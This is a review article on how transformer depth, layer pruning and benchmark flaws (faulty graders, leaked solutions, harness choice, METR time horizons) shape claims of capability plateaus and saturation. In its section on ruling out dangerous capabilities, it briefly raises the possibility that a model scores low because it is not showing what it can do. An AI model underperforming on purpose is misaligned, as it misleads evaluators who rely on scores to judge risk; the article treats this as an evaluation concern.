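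Overall accuracy also plateaued while the models were still failing one type of item. COGS and COGS-vf contain lexical items, in which a familiar word appears in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the model has seen it only as a subject, and structural items, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training. More layers helped with the lexical items, but even the deep models in the largest family consistently failed the structural ones. Overall accuracy levelled off because the models had learned the easier items and extra depth did little for the harder ones. The separate results for lexical and structural items come from single runs. Longer training might have helped, since fine-tuning lasted only 10,000 steps and Murty and colleagues' transformers often learned a structural rule long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

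### Comparing depths at equal loss

The deeper models had lower perplexity as well as better generalisation, so they might have generalised better only because they were better at predicting text. Petty and colleagues tested this with a matched-loss comparison:

1. They took the shallowest model in a family as the reference and noted its perplexity on held-out text at the end of pre-training.
2. For each deeper model, they found the checkpoint at which it had reached the same perplexity.
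3. They fine-tuned the reference model and these checkpoints on the same task.
4. They compared accuracy on the new combinations, then repeated the procedure with deeper reference models.

Deeper models still generalised better. In the 134-million-parameter family, the advantage on COGS continued up to six layers. The deeper models generally reached the reference perplexity earlier in training, so they did better despite having seen less text.

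A second confounder was that deeper models also fitted the fine-tuning examples better. The researchers therefore compared models at the points in fine-tuning where their loss on familiar kinds of COGS sentences was 0.0002. The deeper models again had higher accuracy on the new combinations. The detailed results of both comparisons come from single runs, so small differences between neighbouring depths could be due to chance.

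These results are a counterexample to a strong reading of the perplexity–capability correspondence that Lourie, Cho and colleagues proposed. Greater depth improved generalisation after fine-tuning even among models with the same training data and the same perplexity.

### Removing layers from a finished model

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, studied depth by deleting layers from trained models. Deleting a layer removes its update from the residual stream and also changes the input to every later layer. The damage should be small if the layer had barely changed the stream. Gromov and colleagues therefore looked for blocks of layers whose input and output were similar:

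1. They chose a number of layers, n, to remove.
2. They ran the model on sample texts and measured the angle between the stream entering and the stream leaving each block of n consecutive layers, at the last token of each text.
3. They deleted the block with the smallest average angle and connected the layers on either side.
4. They repaired the model, a step they call healing, by training a small set of added parameters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

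The angle, divided by π so that it runs from 0 to 1, is:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x_in · x_out / (|x_in| · |x_out|) )

The blocks of layers that changed the residual stream least were usually deep in the model, but the last layer changed it a great deal. Across seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat as layers were removed, then fell sharply to chance. The drop came after about 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Other scores changed differently under the same deletions, as the results for Llama-2-70B show.

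| Score | Change as layers are removed | Conclusion from this score alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | Roughly flat, then a fall to chance at 40% to 50% | The model can do without many deep layers |
| Loss on web text, after repair | A slow, smooth rise up to at least 80% | Each layer helps a little, and there is no breaking point |
| GSM8K accuracy | An immediate fall | The model needs its deep layers |
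| HellaSwag accuracy | An immediate fall | The model needs its deep layers |

Before MMLU accuracy collapsed, pruning damage was visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. After the collapse, a model repaired with brief training could have nearly normal loss and still be guessing on MMLU. Without that training, the loss also jumped at about the point where accuracy collapsed, so the training had restored next-token prediction but not the ability to answer the questions. A loss threshold derived from normally trained models may therefore be misleading for pruned ones.

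Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store most of the knowledge that MMLU requires, while the deep layers do more complicated computations, such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered whether pruning causes small errors that build up over a long answer. They had the pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. This is only weak evidence against accumulated errors, because writing out the reasoning had lowered the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so the written steps may not have contributed much to its answers.

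*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives further evidence that the loss of reasoning ability is not just a breakdown in text generation. In Qwen and Llama, the text had not become much more repetitive near the sharpest falls in mathematics and coding scores. When layer 24 of Mistral was removed, repetition rose sharply but scores did not fall, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept generating repetitive text.

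Stable accuracy can also hide a worsening match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues often found this when they removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and tested them on eight datasets. Removing one attention layer even raised Llama-2's accuracy on film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%, and this gain is hard to interpret as a measure of what that layer had contributed.

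### Why accuracy collapses

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, attribute the collapse on multiple-choice tests to the loss of layers in which the model forms its choice. They applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. They then calculated a decision margin for each layer:

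decision margin = average of (score of the correct option − highest score of any other option)

The margin was negative in the early layers and turned positive quite suddenly at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, one option dominated the predictions whatever the question was. The predictions became more varied over the next few layers, before the correct option took the lead.

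Shi and colleagues removed layers one at a time, starting with those that changed the stream least. These were mostly Decisive Phase layers, and accuracy held up. Accuracy collapsed once they began removing Silent Phase layers, and the margin then stayed negative up to the output. Models with a later transition tolerated less pruning. The correlation between the transition layer and the share of layers the researchers could remove was −0.96, but across only three models.

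The account also explains why similar internal states did not guarantee similar answers. After the researchers removed half the layers of Llama-3-8B, the average state in its last layer on ARC Challenge most resembled layer 24 of the original, but the state at the token where the model produced its answer most resembled layer 9. Further training partly restored the transition when 37.5% of the layers were missing, but not when 40.6% or more were.

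Removing individual layers gives a less clear result. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, whose transition is at layer 18. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

| Test | Without layer 16 | Without layer 17 | Without layer 18 | Without layer 19 | Without layers 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 82.8% | 72.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 55.0% |
| HellaSwag | 68.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 37.6% |
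| MMLU | 64.4% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 41.4% |
| BoolQ | 77.9% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| PIQA | 80.3% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 77.1% |

Layer 17 matters for the first three tests, but removing layer 16, which is also in the Silent Phase, did much less harm. Removing layer 17 did no harm on BoolQ and PIQA. The damage therefore depends on the particular layer and test as well as on the phase. The boundary between the phases is a threshold on the average decision margin, so a model with a negative average may still answer many questions correctly. The margin also requires a fixed set of options, so it cannot explain why GSM8K scores fall as soon as pruning begins.

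### What the later layers do

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined unpruned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. Around the middle of the model, the layers' updates to the residual stream became much smaller relative to the stream, and they stayed small until the last few layers. This alone is weak evidence about the use of depth, because the stream grows as updates accumulate, so an update of the same size changes it less.

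They therefore skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates from later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on those updates, but it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the later layers were useful, but they worked largely independently of one another.

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens in a text and measured the effect on later tokens. For most layers in the second half, skipping had almost no effect. The logit lens also showed the predictions moving towards the model's final answer from about the middle layer onwards. The researchers concluded that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes few results that the model reuses for later tokens. This could explain why removing deep layers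 raises the loss before it lowers MMLU accuracy. Any change in the probability of the correct token affects the loss, but accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most probable.

Wei and colleagues had suggested that problems with more steps might require proportionally more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, which averages the layer numbers ℓ after weighting each by its importance e_ℓ, here measured by its effect on later tokens:

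depth score = Σ (ℓ · e_ℓ) / Σ e_ℓ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in a chain of facts. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed. In the same study, smaller transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the flat score is not a fixed limit of the transformer design. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also reports some evidence of flexible depth on a relational reasoning task. The evidence was strongest in models fine-tuned with fewer constraints, which reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier.

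Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation by training linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. The part of each state that the maps failed to predict could still reflect new computations. The researchers also found that deeper models generally performed better among 132 public models, even after controlling for other measures of scale.

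### Measuring effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this change around the middle of a model into a number, its effective depth. They used three different cut-offs:

- **Cosine similarity:** the point where a layer's updates switch from opposing the direction of the residual stream to reinforcing it, on average.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the gap between the logit-lens probabilities and the model's final probabilities falls below half its maximum.
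- **Top-5 overlap:** the first layer where the five most likely tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

They applied these measures to Qwen2.5 models and to versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The results below show the cut-off as a share of the model's layers. AIME24 is a set of problems from a high-school mathematics contest.

| Model and test | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
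|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HellaSwag | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HellaSwag | 69% | 95% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME24 | 64% | 89% | 89% |

By the first measure, 42% of the layers in Qwen2.5-14B come after the cut-off, but by the third only 4% do. The cut-off therefore largely determines how much of the model seems underused. The 7% in the fourth row calls for even more caution, because the same measure gives 89% for the same model on a different test.

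An invented example shows how a half-maximum rule can produce such a jump. Suppose the KL divergence is 12 at the first layer, stays at 7 for the next 19 layers and then drops to 5. Half the maximum is 6, so the effective depth is 21 layers. If the first value were 15 instead, half the maximum would be 7.5 and the effective depth would be two layers, even though the values at all later layers were the same.

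Hu and colleagues found that the effective share of layers stayed roughly constant as models grew, and that it was no higher in models trained to reason at length. They also concluded that harder tasks did not make models use more depth, although in all three 14B models the cosine cut-off came three or four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag. They acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable, so such small differences are hard to interpret. The layers after the cut-off may still be refining the prediction, so a roughly constant share does not establish that those layers are idle.

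### Correlated updates and unused layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for a different quantity. They measure how similar the accumulated states are across all the layers of a model:

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 · Σₖ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1, and ρ(k) is the average similarity, measured by CKA, between states k layers apart. D_eff equals L if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

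A low value can look like evidence of wasted layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, D_eff is only about 1.5, although the model has 32 layers. But Gahtan and colleagues prove that D_eff would be below 2 even if every layer added something completely different. Suppose the updates are equal in size and unrelated to one another. The state after 21 layers then contains everything in the state after 20, plus one more update, so the two are very similar. In general, the similarity between the states after ℓ and m layers is ℓ/m, where ℓ is the smaller number. Putting these values into the formula gives:

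D_eff = 2L / (L + 1)

For 32 layers, this is 1.94, so Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.5 should be compared with 1.94, not 32. An untrained copy with random parameters scored about 1.1, so a low value results largely from the way transformers add updates together.

In 15 of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested, D_eff was still 20% to 44% below this reference. The gap remained when they recalculated the reference using the actual sizes of the updates and the state entering the first layer. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference fell below the models' D_eff. They concluded that the gap largely reflects correlated updates and is not evidence of unused layers.

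Their argument is strongest against the view that similar states prove layers are idle. It does not refute Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments, which measured each layer's effect directly. D_eff also does not predict how many layers a model can lose. It is only 3% to 5% of the layer count in most of the larger models, whereas pruning experiments often suggest that 25% to 50% of the layers can be removed. Gahtan and colleagues explain that D_eff describes how varied the states are, while pruning measures how well the model still performs a particular task.

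Layers with similar updates may even be useful because they are similar. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar estimates and their errors partly cancel. If the errors of 40 such layers were independent, removing 20 layers would double the variance of the average without removing any distinct step in the computation. Loss would rise gradually, and accuracy could stay flat until the errors changed the top-ranked answer.

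## When a score near the top of a test counts as saturation

Accuracy can stop rising because the best models already answer nearly all of a test's questions correctly. The test is then saturated, even if models could still improve at the ability it measures. Faulty answer keys, leaked solutions and the way evaluators run a model can also make the score too high or too low.

### When a test stops separating the best models

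Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They drew most of their candidates from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and m is the size of the test. The index is 1 when the two models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of one point gave an index of 0.92.

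By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. These counts depend heavily on m. Normally m would be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The formula therefore treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. The last column of the table applies the same formula with m equal to n.

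| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model, in points | Published index | Index if m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

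When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index also measures only whether the top models are tied, not whether they are near the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table although its top models scored only about 79%. Its scores have stagnated rather than saturated, and a better model could score clearly higher than the others.

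Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap gives a lower index.

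Several features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful effect of secrecy. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

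Even a valid score near the maximum can hide a weakness if most questions are easy, just as average accuracy on the compositional tasks hid the models' failures on deeply nested sentences.

### Faulty graders and leaked solutions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. Its answer counts as correct only if the new code passes every hidden test. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

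OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- In 5.1%, there were other faults.

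One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail by choosing a different name.

About 82 of the 138 audited problems were flawed, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass those problems and all the others were sound, the highest valid score would be roughly 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have fewer than 3 points left to gain instead of 19. The true ceiling could be higher, since some of the flawed problems may be very difficult rather than impossible. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, so the audit could not measure how often lenient tests accept a wrong solution.

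Models can also pass flawed tests because they have seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and these made up 6.2 points of its score on the full benchmark. For one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

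To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers over 15 turns for each problem. On some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it does not show how many points they gained from it. Leaked solutions raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score of about 80% is hard to interpret as a measure of programming ability.

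OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too.

FrontierMath had similar flaws. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest set, these changes affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If all 19 errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version of Tier 4.

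Faults in the grading program can have the same effect. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had already repaired one in January, which allowed it to credit GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 for a problem they had answered correctly. According to Backlist, which relays Epoch's posts, the June correction raised scores generally but left the models in broadly the same order. The faulty version was therefore nearly as good for comparing models, but a researcher who required a score of 70% might have rejected a model that deserved to pass.

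OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models might have an advantage on those problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier test that provides some evidence against this. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch had withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, for a total of eight different problems, and five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. Eight problems are too few to exclude a small advantage, and the set of problems the model solved changed between runs.

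The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of them, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. The problems also require answers that a program can check, and a near-perfect score does not establish that a model can write a rigorous proof or choose a good research question.

### The software that runs the model

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the same model can score far below the maximum or almost perfectly, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game state to the model and returns the model's actions. ARC Prize, which created the test, ran Astra with two harnesses and reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

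The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
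|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The six settings score within 3.2 points of one another with the Provider Adapter, so the test can hardly distinguish them. With the Standard harness, their scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so whether this test is saturated depends on the harness as well as the test itself.

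Two months before Astra's results, OpenAI traced a similar difference in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

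Comparisons between models can therefore mislead if the harnesses differ. Many reports, including the news site TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still did much better, but the gap was 55 points instead of 92. TNW corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

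ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the tools its developer intended. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a developer who will deploy the model with those tools.

The scoring rule also limits what a high score can show. ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how efficiently it acts compared with people. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who completed the level, yet scored 98.6%. The rule evidently leaves little room to reward a model for being more efficient than people, although counting actions could still distinguish two such models. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals and cover a narrow range of situations.

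### Time horizons and the choice of pass mark

A test whose results are not percentages can also have too few hard questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

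METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs for the task. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the time horizon is:

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply that β is about 0.58, and the formula then gives a horizon for any other pass mark.

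| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The other three rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the two published horizons lead to different conclusions about progress. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%.

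A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reader can't tell from the horizon alone which of these tasks GPT-5 can do reliably.

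Long horizons are also uncertain because there are few long tasks. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but no task takes longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. If a model passed all of them, the formula would have no finite best estimate, because a larger h would always fit better.

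Results become unstable near the end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated this as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

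A few tasks also had a large influence. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of AI research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than Opus 4.5. Leaked solutions could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR also points to the model's strong results on similar research tasks in its model card, the developer's report on its tests. It suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

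The times assigned to the longest tasks are probably also too high. When no human has successfully completed a task, researchers estimate how long it would take, and about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the scale. METR's rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

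### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Developers also use task scores to judge whether a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI, for instance, tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models. METR prioritizes time horizon measurements that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI.

To rule a capability out, evaluators need an upper limit on what a model can do. Suppose a particular cyberattack is at least as difficult as the tasks in a test. If a model fails those tasks even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, they have good reason to conclude that it can't carry out the attack. If it passes, they can no longer rule the attack out, but they also can't conclude that the model could carry it out, since a real attack may be harder than the test.

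A maximum score does not set an upper limit on a model's ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI figures reported by the software developer Simon Willison. A more capable model would also score 100%, so evaluators could not use ExploitBench to show that Astra lacked a more advanced skill. ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, could still measure progress, since Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%.

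A score below the ceiling does not necessarily rule out danger. An attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. But a model that succeeds only occasionally can still be dangerous, so evaluators trying to rule out a capability need a much lower pass mark than customers who want reliable work. For Opus 4.5, even a 20% pass mark implies a horizon of about 52 hours, well beyond METR's longest task.

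Leaked solutions can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, while faulty tests can make it seem safer. If 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 70%. A developer who cleared any model scoring below 75% as lacking advanced programming ability would then clear a model that had it. A poor harness creates the same risk. If the limit were 25% on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it with the official harness and above it with OpenAI's settings. A model may also score low because it is not showing what it can do.

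## Controls to run before calling a plateau saturation

A model's score may stop rising because the model has nothing left to learn about the property being tested. It may also stop because the test has too few questions to detect a small gain, the answer key is partly wrong, the developer chose a poor learning rate, or the model can already answer nearly every question using a shortcut. Each explanation predicts a different result in some further experiment, so a researcher can check them one by one.

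### Eight controls in order

The first three controls need only the test and the saved checkpoints, while the last two need access to the model's internal state.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim, threshold and scoring rule in advance | The researcher picked a threshold the model had already crossed | The model misses the threshold |
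| 2. Estimate chance and the ceiling | Guessing, or a faulty answer key that caps the score | For onset, a score compatible with guessing; for saturation, a score clearly below the ceiling |
| 3. Add a continuous score | Pass-or-fail scoring hides gradual change | For saturation, the continuous score keeps improving |
| 4. Train several seeds and tune the baselines | An unusual run, or poor training settings | Other seeds disagree, or a better-tuned model scores higher |
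| 5. Compare at matched loss | A difference between models only reflects how well they predict text | A model with the same loss scores clearly higher |
| 6. Test items where surface cues and the rule disagree | The model uses a shortcut | Accuracy on these items is low or still rising |
| 7. Run probe baselines | The probe learned the property by itself | The probe does as well on an untrained model or on random labels |
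| 8. Intervene causally | The model holds the information but does not use it | Changing the information leaves the answers unchanged |

Not every claim needs all eight.

| Control | Onset | Competence | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance and ceiling | Chance | Both | Both |
| Continuous score | If accuracy is flat | No | Yes |
| Several seeds | Yes | No | Yes |
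| Tuned baselines | No | No | Yes |
| Matched loss | No | No | Yes |
| Items where cue and rule disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe baselines and causal intervention | For claims about internal structure | For claims about internal structure | Yes |

A claim of saturation needs every control because any remaining improvement refutes it. A claim of competence is about one model, which may have learned a rule even if models trained from other seeds did not. Claims about onset usually concern a training recipe, so they need several runs. They also need test items on which the shortcut fails, or the researcher may have found only when the model began using the shortcut.

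### Fixing the claim and the scoring rule

The scoring rule can matter more than the threshold. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its GSM8K responses, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing both numbers could put the model on either side of a 50% threshold.

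A classification rule fixed in advance can still mislabel a learning curve. Lam-Muir preregistered an automatic classifier for the shape of learning curves. While the English-like model was learning three-step questions, its accuracy on four-step questions was zero at 71.3% of the measured points and very low at the others. The classifier still labelled the curve a gradual climb, because it relied on the highest point and one lucky measurement was enough to produce that label. Lam-Muir reported the label but based the interpretation on the raw curve.

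### Error bars on a flat curve

Suppose a model answers 480 of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error of this accuracy is 0.88 percentage points, from the formula for the spread of guessers' scores with 96% in place of the chance level. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, either way. A later checkpoint that scores 97% has answered only five more questions correctly, a gain too small to distinguish from luck in the choice of questions.

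Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score, but warns that the simple formula understates it when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the formula gave a standard error of 0.44, which rose to 1.34 after Miller allowed for the grouping. Agreement sentences generated from a few templates have the same problem.

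The formula also fails for top scores on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

Two checkpoints usually answer the same questions, so a researcher can compare them question by question. If d is the share of questions that only one of the two checkpoints answers correctly, and Δ is the change in accuracy, then:

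SE of the change = √( (d − Δ²) / n )

With 500 questions, d at 2% and no net change, this gives 0.63 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.24 points. But equal scores don't guarantee that d is small. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found 145 with identical accuracies. In 128 of those, the two models answered different questions correctly.

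Every checkpoint on a training curve answers the same questions, so the curve doesn't show the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that even a gap between two runs that persists along the whole curve may depend on those questions. When Wang compared two training runs question by question on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The averaging also blurs any change within those five checkpoints, so it suits slow trends better than sudden changes.

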